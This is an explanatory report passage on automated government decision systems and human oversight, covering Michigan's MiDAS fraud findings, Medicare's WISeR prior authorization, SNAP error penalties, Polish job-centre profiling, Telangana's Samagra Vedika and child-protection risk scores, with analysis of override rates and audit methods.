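The interim review suggests that adding staff did not prevent many errors because most came from averaging wages, a method the agency had adopted as policy. Averaged wages explained 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, while all other reasons together led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed. Adding staff had not corrected such a method in Robodebt either.

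A person with more time might have caught some of the other errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision, and nobody had gone back to the case.

The files in the Cahoo lawsuit show that human "involvement" in a case could be minimal. Steps that MiDAS carried out automatically were marked "batch", and steps that an employee carried out were marked with the employee's username. An employee opened Kristen Mendyk's three cases, but MiDAS then automatically moved them from pending to decided to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless said that an examiner had made the findings. In Hyon Pak's case, a staff member typed in handwritten answers from more than two years earlier and opened the issues. About four hours later, MiDAS automatically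 closed them as fraud.

Michelle Davison's file names employees beside every relevant step except one. The agency had mailed the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice. Davison then telephoned with her new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire, and it issued another fraud finding two and a half weeks later. She won a late appeal in 2017.

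Staff who decided such cases used the same logic trees as MiDAS, which required a fraud finding when a claimant did not reply. The companies that helped build the system argued that people had decided most of the five claims, but the judge allowed the case to continue because the rules compelled the result either way. If staff followed the rules, they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and they could learn very little about a claimant's intent from an unanswered questionnaire.

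Staff who handled cases later in the process could do even less. According to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the head of the collections unit had no power to stop a collection. If claimants called to dispute a fraud finding, the unit told them to hang up and call customer service. The bankruptcy staff assembled files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

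The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. This would probably have been better than no review. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer and not to agree with it, which would have made agreeing easier and encouraged automation bias. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered doing so too punitive. That reluctance might have protected some claimants.

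### How it ended, and what the courts decided

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off MiDAS's automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after employees warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had earlier recommended against the logic trees for fraud, without success. In September, the US Department of Labor told Moffet-Massey that a fraud finding needed a full investigation and "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November.

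Appeals had been a slow way to correct the findings. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

A federal lawsuit led to a settlement in early 2017. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the terms, several of which correct specific steps in the old process. Trained staff must review every potential fraud case. The agency must obtain wage records that it can match to particular weeks, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal is pending. The weekly wage records matter most for accuracy because averaging wages caused many of the errors that staff had failed to stop.

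By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Many people whose fraud findings it reversed had nothing to get back because they had never paid. In the interim review, the agency owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases.

Compensation for the harm took longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could sue the state for money when it violated their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older legal test and denied damages under it in this case. The state paid $20 million, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*. This was separate from the refunds, which came to a similar amount.

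The claimants were less successful against individual officials. The federal trial court found that the agency's forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud, and it let claims against Moffet-Massey and Geskey continue. An appeals court ended those claims because the procedures had not violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

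### Medicare's WISeR programme

The penalties gave Michigan a financial reason to find fraud. A new programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people, creates a more direct incentive by paying private companies for refusing requests. WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors either ask for approval before the treatment or risk being refused payment afterwards. Six technology companies use AI to help handle the requests.

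The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has a reasonable case for advance checks. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), it cites an earlier scheme that checked repeated non-emergency ambulance trips in advance and reduced spending without harming quality of care or access to it. But GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, points out that Medicare normally pays its contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. WISeR's contractors instead receive a share of the money Medicare does not spend.

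CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician or clinical reviewer to review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. The software can therefore approve a request by itself but cannot refuse one. This is sensible, and the opposite of Michigan's default, under which the computer could find fraud just because a person had not replied.

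However, the contractor hires the clinician and earns a payment only if the request is refused. CMS limits this incentive by paying only once per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. The contractor must cover the cost of every resubmission and earns nothing if a later review or appeal overturns the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccuracy or delay.

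Whether a wrongful refusal is still profitable depends partly on how many doctors give up. Suppose a refusal earns the contractor $200 and reviewing a second request costs it $50. A doctor whose request met the criteria will succeed on resubmission with probability q, and otherwise gives up. Leaving aside audits, the contractor can expect to gain

$200 × (1 − q) − $50 × q = $200 − $250q.

This is positive if fewer than 80% of the wrongly refused requests are resubmitted and approved. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show why CMS cannot rely on resubmissions alone. Its audits need to include refusals that no doctor challenged.

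Early records suggest that WISeR, Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment, has been poorly administered, but leave the accuracy of its decisions unclear. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) concludes from about 1,000 pages of government records that WISeR has caused widespread delays and denials. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the records. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes a later batch, which contains CMS's warnings to four of the six contractors. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. CMS also questioned the Washington contractor's "denial patterns". Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary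 care.

In Texas, only about 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The contractor there says it never uses its technology to deny care. If that is true, people made all the refusals, and automation bias would not explain any wrong ones, though missing paperwork or the payment terms might.

TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes research that found use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states, compared with others, during the first six months. The researchers could not tell how much of the care patients did not receive was wasteful. To find out, independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of refusals, along with cases in which the doctor never requested approval. Congress may not wait for that evidence. A House committee voted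 in June to bar federal spending on WISeR, and the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026.

### Food stamps and the errors that do not count

States are now buying AI tools for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), commonly called food stamps. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while states decide who gets them. Blake explains in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that, under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits themselves. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year. Only nine states were below 6%, and the others would owe roughly $9 billion in total at that year's rates, according to an estimate reported in Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026).

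The error rate includes both overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, but States Newsroom reports that it does not count wrongful rejections. Suppose a family applies for $500 a month and there is a 20% chance that it does not qualify. If the state pays, it adds an expected $100 a month to its recorded errors. If it refuses, it adds nothing, but the family loses an expected $400 a month in benefits it was owed. A state that wants to avoid the federal penalty therefore has a reason to refuse doubtful applications.

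Michigan's health department, which is separate from the unemployment agency, is among the buyers. It uses a tool built on Google's AI platform to read case files and flag discrepancies before the department pays. Staff could check only a small number of cases by hand. The department says its eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. David Knezek, its chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool would target the cases most likely to contain a payment error, and later that it would target those "most likely for fraud". Payment errors are usually honest mistakes, and MiDAS treated such mistakes as fraud.

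Nevada and West Virginia have also invested in such tools. The Florida legislature set aside $4 million for one, according to Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor*. The software company SAS, once a defendant in the MiDAS lawsuit, sells a food-stamp product that it says has gone from "nice-to-have" to "must-have" for states worried about their budgets.

These tools could help families as well as states. Underpayments count towards the error rate, so states have a reason to correct any that the software finds, and catching an overpayment early can spare a family having to repay it. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Amanda Renteria, the head of the non-profit Code for America, advises trying the tools in small counties first and watching for sharp falls in the number of people who qualify. States could also have staff re-examine a random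 sample of rejected applications and publish how many were wrongly rejected. The federal government could then count those mistakes in the error rate that determines the penalty, which would remove much of the incentive to reject applications.

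## Poland and Telangana: officials who could overrule the computer

Michigan's health department says its staff remain responsible for every food-stamp decision. Clerks in Polish job centres and welfare officials in the Indian state of Telangana had a similar responsibility, and could reject the computer's result if they gave reasons.

### How Poland scored unemployed people

Until 2014, Polish clerks chose help for each unemployed person. Most people belonged to a legal category that qualified them for almost every programme, but job centres could afford places for only a few of them. The government thought this inefficient and introduced three "profiles of assistance", each with its own list of permitted help. *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), a judgment of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), describes how clerks assigned the profiles.

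The clerk filled in an electronic questionnaire with 24 questions. The software answered the first eight from the person's registration, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. The clerk then asked about such things as skills, transport, how the person was looking for work, and why they had registered. People answered in their own words, and the clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Most questions allowed only one answer, so the clerk sometimes had to decide which of a person's reasons mattered most.

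The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, 0 to 8 points on one of two scales, "distance from the labour market" or "readiness" to enter it. More points meant worse prospects. The software gave the most points for low education, long unemployment, not looking for work independently, and registering in order to claim social assistance. The totals determined the person's profile. The shares in the last column come from HIIG.

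| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People with the best prospects | Job placement; training, start-up money and vouchers only in justified cases | 2% |
| II | People with middling prospects | Job placement, training, subsidies and nearly every other programme | 65% |
| III | People at risk of exclusion, or thought not to want a job | Group counselling, workshops, special programmes and supported employment | 33% |

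Profile III was supposed to provide the most intensive support, but job centres seldom offered its programmes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to this profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

A woman in the Poznań region applied for a grant to continue her education. The job centre refused because a questionnaire had put her in profile III four months earlier, and only profile II included such grants. In September 2016 a court overturned the refusal. The judges said profiling was meant to find the help best suited to a person's life, so officials could not apply a computer system mechanically. They told the job centre to assess her needs again and reconsider the grant. The job centre had followed the computer's classification too rigidly, and a clerk could have avoided this by updating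 her profile.

Job seekers did not know that the formula was also meant to produce groups of target sizes. Internal ministry documents show that its designers adjusted it to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A person's category therefore depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in it, which makes it hard to say what a correct result would have been.

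### How often clerks changed a profile, and why

A clerk who disagreed with the score could choose another profile, but had to enter a detailed justification, which wasn't required for agreeing. Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles, according to an often-quoted figure, and later research puts the share below 4%. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal said that there was no complete, up-to-date information on the subject.

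The judges had a 2015 survey of 35 job centres by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Some offices changed profiles fairly often on the clerk's initiative, while others almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person asked in writing. Rates differed substantially even between offices with similar numbers of clients, which a national average hides. The score's accuracy seems unlikely to have varied that much between towns, so local habits and instructions probably explain much of the difference.

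Trust in the computer does not seem to be the main reason for the low rate. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. The official handbook may have discouraged clerks from acting on these doubts. It discussed changing a profile only when the clerk thought someone had answered dishonestly, and gave no guidance on honest answers that produced an unsuitable result. *How Context Matters*, a study of oversight in Polish job centres, finds that clerks' behaviour depended on policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention and reasoning.

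Some clerks also disagreed with the computer less openly, by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted. For example, a clerk who thought a man needed a training course could record a more promising reason for registering, and the software would then put him in profile II. The records would show that the clerk had accepted the computer's result. The official override rate therefore leaves out an unknown number of cases in which clerks used their discretion.

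### The ruling and the repeal

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. The commissioner's first complaint was that people had no separate right to appeal against their profile. The judges rejected it because a profile did not finally settle anyone's rights. People could challenge it later, when a job centre refused them a particular kind of help or removed their unemployed status, and the Poznań case showed that this could work. Separate appeals would also have cost money and slowed the job centres down.

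The judges' reasoning protects only people who know what to ask for. Someone who never applied for a course because profile III excluded it had no refusal to challenge. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska are more critical of profiling than the judges were, and argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that it shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

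The commissioner won on the other complaint. The Polish constitution requires parliament to decide by statute what personal information the authorities may collect, but parliament had left that decision to a minister. The judges gave the government 12 months to replace the provision, and profiling ended in 2019. The judges did not rule on whether the scores were accurate or whether clerks reviewed them properly.

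### Samagra Vedika and the car that did not exist

In Telangana, a mistake could leave a family without food. The state sells rice to poor households for one rupee a kilogram, while the market price is about 40. To qualify, a family must have a low income, no car, no business such as a shop, and no member with a regular job. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and inspecting documents. In 2016 the state introduced Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation carried out with Al Jazeera, describes how the system affected food subsidies.

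The difficult part is working out which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explains how this is done, using a technique called entity resolution. The software cleans the data and groups similar records so that it doesn't have to compare every possible pair. It then scores each pair within a group by how closely details such as names, addresses and birth dates agree, and joins the records it classifies as the same person's. Exact matching would fail to link the records of a man who appears as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one database and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. Software that tolerates such differences will link them, but it will also sometimes join the records of two people with similar names.

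Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. Her late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, but Telangana's Samagra Vedika system wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. The state cancelled the family's food card in 2016, and in 2021 officials rejected Bee's application for a new one because of the car.

Under the state's instructions, officials still had to verify applications physically. They also had to consult the system before deciding, and could then accept its result or give reasons and evidence for deciding differently. According to the Pulitzer Center, they often accepted the system's result even when families proved their case. Bee says nobody came to her home, where 13 people share three rooms. With help from a charity, she traced the car to its real owner. The officials agreed the match was wrong, but then refused her because of the family's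 income, which the reporters say was within the limit.

The officials had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and a visit would have given them epistemic access. But as in Poland, they needed evidence only to disagree with the computer, and a visit takes far longer than reading a screen.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, defended the system by saying that the old visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is a serious argument, because an official who decides alone after a private visit can take a bribe. However, the state could have made officials document their visits and had someone else check a sample of the records. The state has also made its own system hard to check. It refused to release the source code because the developer, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it, and Amnesty International abandoned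 a technical audit for lack of access.

### What the court-ordered checks found

The activist S. Q. Masood sued Telangana for cancelling about 1.9 million food cards without a hearing. On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to conduct a field verification of all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives from 2016. The court also asked what field checks the state had made before cancelling them.

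The order does not mention an algorithm, although Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports that the state had relied on one. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all the cancellations. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* cites a state affidavit that counts 1,861,171 of them since 2014, two years before the system was introduced, and links them to a search for duplicates using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number.

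By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. Only about a quarter of the affected families had applied, and they may have had stronger cases than the rest, so the share of all cards wrongly rejected could be lower than the 7.5% that the Pulitzer Center gives as a minimum. The only firm minimum is the 15,471 approvals, or 0.8% of all the cancelled cards, and even this assumes that every approved family had also been eligible when it lost its card.

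The true share could also be well above 7.5%. Some families will have moved, died out or never heard about the process, and officials who had trusted the computer may have done so again. The state said that the system linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. The 7.5% figure does not refute that claim, because it measures eligibility rather than false matches. A family may be eligible for reasons unrelated to a false match, or ineligible despite one.

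In January 2024 Telangana was using the same technology, Samagra Vedika, to screen applications for new ration cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). The state has since become much more generous with cards. Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* reports that the state issued 1,632,810 new cards between January 2025 and August 2026. Figures in The New Indian Express' *Telangana to distribute 1.05 crore laminated ration cards from Independence Day* suggest that about nine in ten families now have a ration card. It is unclear how many of the new cards went to families who had lost an old one, or whether Samagra Vedika still screens applicants.

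### How to read an override rate

A low override rate, as the Child Benefit case illustrated, fits both an accurate system and inattentive reviewers. An invented example shows that it also leaves open whether review reduces errors at all. A computer decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers fix 100 of the wrong results, but they also change 95 of the 9,500 correct results to wrong ones. They have changed 195 results, an override rate of 1.95%. The number of errors after review is

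500 − 100 + 95 = 495.

All that work has removed five errors. Other groups of reviewers could have the same override rate and do much better or much worse:

| Wrong results fixed | Correct results spoiled | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 5 | 1.95% | 315 |
| 100 | 95 | 1.95% | 495 |
| 5 | 190 | 1.95% | 685 |

What matters is how well reviewers can tell wrong results from right ones. Let e be the share of results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that reviewers fix, and f the share of correct results that they spoil. The override rate is ec + (1 − e)f, but review reduces the error rate by ec − (1 − e)f. It therefore helps only if

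c ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e.

With 5% of results wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one. In the example, they fix 20% of wrong results and spoil 1% of correct ones, a ratio of 20, which is barely enough. If only 1% of results were wrong, the ratio would have to exceed 99. Well-meaning reviewers can therefore more easily add more errors than they fix when the computer is more accurate.

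One solution is to give reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the agency can identify 1,000 cases that contain 300 of the 500 errors, for instance because the names in the matched records differ slightly. Reviewers as accurate as before would fix 60 of these errors and spoil seven of the 700 correct results. That leaves 447 errors, fewer than when they reviewed all 10,000 cases. The other 200 errors would reach people without review, so the agency would still need a good complaints process.

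These sums give every error equal weight, which is wrong for food subsidies. If the 100 corrections restored rice to hungry families and the 95 new errors gave it to families slightly over the income limit, the review was well worth having. An agency should count wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately.

Reviewers cannot correct more results than they change, so a low override rate limits how many errors they could have fixed. If Polish clerks changed 0.58% of profiles, they corrected at most 58 in every 10,000 that way. They would have missed at least 442 of the 500 errors if the formula was wrong in 5% of cases, but could have caught them all if it was wrong in only 0.5%. Only an independent estimate of the error rate could show which figure is closer.

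### What an audit has to measure

The most direct test of whether reviewers defer to the computer is to plant errors. An auditor takes files whose right answer is known, attaches a wrong result to some of them, and mixes all of them into the reviewers' ordinary work. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of c. Some of the files need correct results, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The agency must intercept the planted errors before they take effect, so that the test harms nobody outside the office.

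Seeded errors have to resemble real ones. In Telangana, a car registered to someone with an entirely different name would be too easy to catch, but Syed Hyder Ali's car would be a fair test. Reviewers may also take more care if they know they are being tested. The method also has limited precision. In the example above, review would stop reducing errors if reviewers spoiled 1.05% of correct results instead of 1%, a difference too small for any practical test to detect. A test could easily distinguish the reviewers in the example from ones who fix 190 errors and spoil five correct results.

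An auditor can estimate how many errors get through by having independent officials decide a random sample of cases again. These officials should see the evidence but neither the computer's result nor the first official's decision. The sample must include cases in which the first official agreed with the computer, because the official may simply have deferred to it. In Telangana, officials from another district could have visited 1,000 families chosen at random from all those who had lost their cards. If they had found that 7.5% were eligible, the margin of error would have been less than two percentage points either way. That would have been much better evidence of the error rate than the 205,734 applications, which came only from families who chose to apply. However, only the larger exercise could restore cards to thousands of people.

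Independent officials make mistakes too, so two of them should decide some of the same cases separately. If they often disagree, the auditor cannot assume either one is right. This would have been a particular problem in Poland, where the ministry had tuned the formula to fill quotas. An audit there could have shown whether experienced advisers would choose the same profile, but the ministry would have had to track whether people found work to learn whether the profile was useful.

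Appeals can reveal faults that neither method was designed to detect, because claimants know things that are not in the file. An agency should publish how many people appeal, how many succeed and why, and report separately the cases in which a reviewer agreed with the computer and those in which the reviewer changed its result. As in Michigan, the success rate does not measure the error rate. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about mistakes in the claimant's favour, and they can be missing where the harm is greatest. Telangana cancelled cards without notice, and a family that does not know its record lists a car cannot explain that the car belongs to someone else.

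Finally, an auditor should check for changes made before the final result was recorded. If the software keeps every version of a questionnaire, the auditor can see when a clerk changed an answer after seeing the score and whether the change moved the person into another profile. Some changes will be honest corrections, but if many move people from just below a threshold to just above it, clerks are probably overruling the computer without recording it.

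## Child-protection screening: reviewers who corrected the machine

An auditor can test reviewers by planting wrong results among their ordinary cases, but no responsible child-protection agency would do this, because one missed report could lead to a child's death. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created something close to such a test. For about a year and a half from August 2016, it produced wrong risk scores for some of the families whom callers had reported to the county. The workers deciding which families to investigate were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

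### From a phone call to an investigation

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. State law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse. Most reports allege neglect instead, and the county can choose which of those to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) that the county investigated 44% of those neglect reports between 2010 and 2019.

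Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a report. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. A hotline worker takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. After making the recommendation, the worker runs the tool, which gives a risk score from 1 to 20. A supervisor reads the whole report and makes the final decision.

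The first version of the tool contained two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen described an investigation as mandatory, but a supervisor could still decline to investigate if they documented the reasons. Later versions predict only foster care.

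### When the score was wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what workers did during the fault. Some database searches had returned zero even though the county held records, so a parent with a long history of contact with child services could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate or was already investigating, which left 11,802 reports.

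Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They also resisted scores that were too high, though mainly at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

After the tool was introduced, the workers still investigated about 45% of reports overall. But among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so they had not simply ignored the tool.

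The reviewers probably did not recognise the wrong scores as errors. They had heard the caller's account and could open the same county records that the tool had misread. They had made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to interpret the records. The tool displayed neither explanations for its scores nor the data behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a summary of the data might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original records.

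Catching some errors does not make decisions better overall. Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, but they rejected 34% of all the labels, including many correct ones. Let e be the share of labels that were mistaken. The rejected mistakes then made up 0.43e of all labels, and the rejected correct labels made up 0.34 − 0.43e. The workers removed more errors than they added only if

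0.43e > 0.34 − 0.43e, or e > 0.40.

Probably fewer than 40% of the labels were mistaken, because most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. If a correct label always meant that the county should investigate, the workers would have done better to accept every label. But even a correctly calculated score mostly summarises a family's past, and someone can make a baseless report about a family with a bad history.

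Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. The investigators do not see the score, so this suggests that the workers were right to worry about the first group. The workers' decisions to turn families away can't be checked this way, because nobody investigated those families.

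### The racial gap, with and without workers

About half of the county's neglect reports involve a Black child, although Black residents make up 13.5% of its population. Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no one else. In their original analysis, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher under the workers' actual decisions. After the county sent the researchers corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

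| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the score alone would have meant investigating many more children of both races, so the comparison with the workers' decisions is not quite even. Investigating only the children with a mandatory label would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still wider than the workers' gap.

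A narrower gap isn't necessarily better, since children in one group may face more danger, for example because more of them are poor. The researchers therefore also compared accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Better data might not settle the question, because an investigation can itself lead to foster care, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

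The workers explained why they disagreed with the tool in July 2021, when the researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Several complained that the tool did not properly account for what the caller had just reported. They also thought it scored families too high for using many public services, while richer families' visits to private therapists did not appear in county records. One family that had used public mental-health services more than 50 times received the maximum score of 20, but the worker saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in juvenile custody. In another case, the tool recommended no investigation of a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The worker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar one before.

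Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so discounting old or irrelevant records would narrow the racial gap even if workers never thought about race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account by the same team, describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to a family's current situation. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Other workers did think about race, because they believed people were quicker to report Black families. These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data and concerned a newer version of the tool.

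The table also shows that the racial gap in workers' decisions was nearly as small before they had the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period and found that introducing the tool narrowed the gap. Rittenhouse's coauthors Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped build the tool, so they have an interest in the result, but the study covers 79,725 neglect reports. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and the tool reduced this difference by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6.0 points, among the reports with the highest scores, which the county investigates by default unless a supervisor objects. That default seems to have reduced the disparity in workers' decisions, while Cheng and colleagues found that workers reduced the disparity the score would have produced alone. The two findings can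 both be true because Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the score alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who didn't have the tool.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer mistakes of both kinds. The share of neglect reports that the county declined to investigate, but in which a child entered foster care within six months, fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the agency may have contributed. The overall racial gap widened again in later years, though the reduction among the highest scores lasted.

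### The critics and the county's reply

Critics object to more than the tool's error rate. The American Civil Liberties Union found that it led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) discusses research arguing that the child-welfare system watches some families too closely and that tools like this build the resulting bias into their scores. Virginia Eubanks, whose 2018 book *Automating Inequality* criticised the tool, worried that the county might one day save money by letting it decide alone.

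The county replies that the tool supports workers and never decides by itself, and that race is not among its inputs. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) also disputed that the tool penalises poverty, saying that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had. The second version, introduced in November 2018, stopped using benefit records as a predictor. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page cites an ethical review and an independent evaluation.

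That evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), had more mixed results than the county's summary of its safeguards might suggest. According to Cheng and colleagues, accuracy improved for the children whom workers investigated and may have fallen slightly for those they did not.

The reply about benefits also does not answer all of the criticism. As one supervisor told the researchers, other records that poorer families are more likely to have, such as public mental-health treatment, can still raise a score. The tool also predicts whether a court will remove a child, which depends partly on how the agency treats the family. An official who equated this prediction with danger to the child would be making the error of hyper-rationalism. Testing the score against harm requires records from outside the child-welfare system. Researchers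 in Colorado obtained such records from hospitals.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see the tool's score, from 1 to 20, for about half of the families, chosen at random. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The researchers followed the trial's 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. The figures below come from the February 2026 version of the paper, which corrects earlier drafts.

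Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, a fall of 0.034 admissions per child from an average of 0.166. The evidence is suggestive (p = 0.068), and the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. They found no clear change in foster care entries or repeat reports, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in foster care entries.

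The workers investigated about 30% of reports. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than children with low ones, whether or not the team could see the score, so the results did not come from workers following the score. Instead, teams with the tool chose different children from among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries in 6% of the children they visited without the tool and in about 11% with it. The children whom teams chose not to investigate also had fewer of the relevant hospital visits afterwards when teams had the tool, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising families who did not need an investigation.

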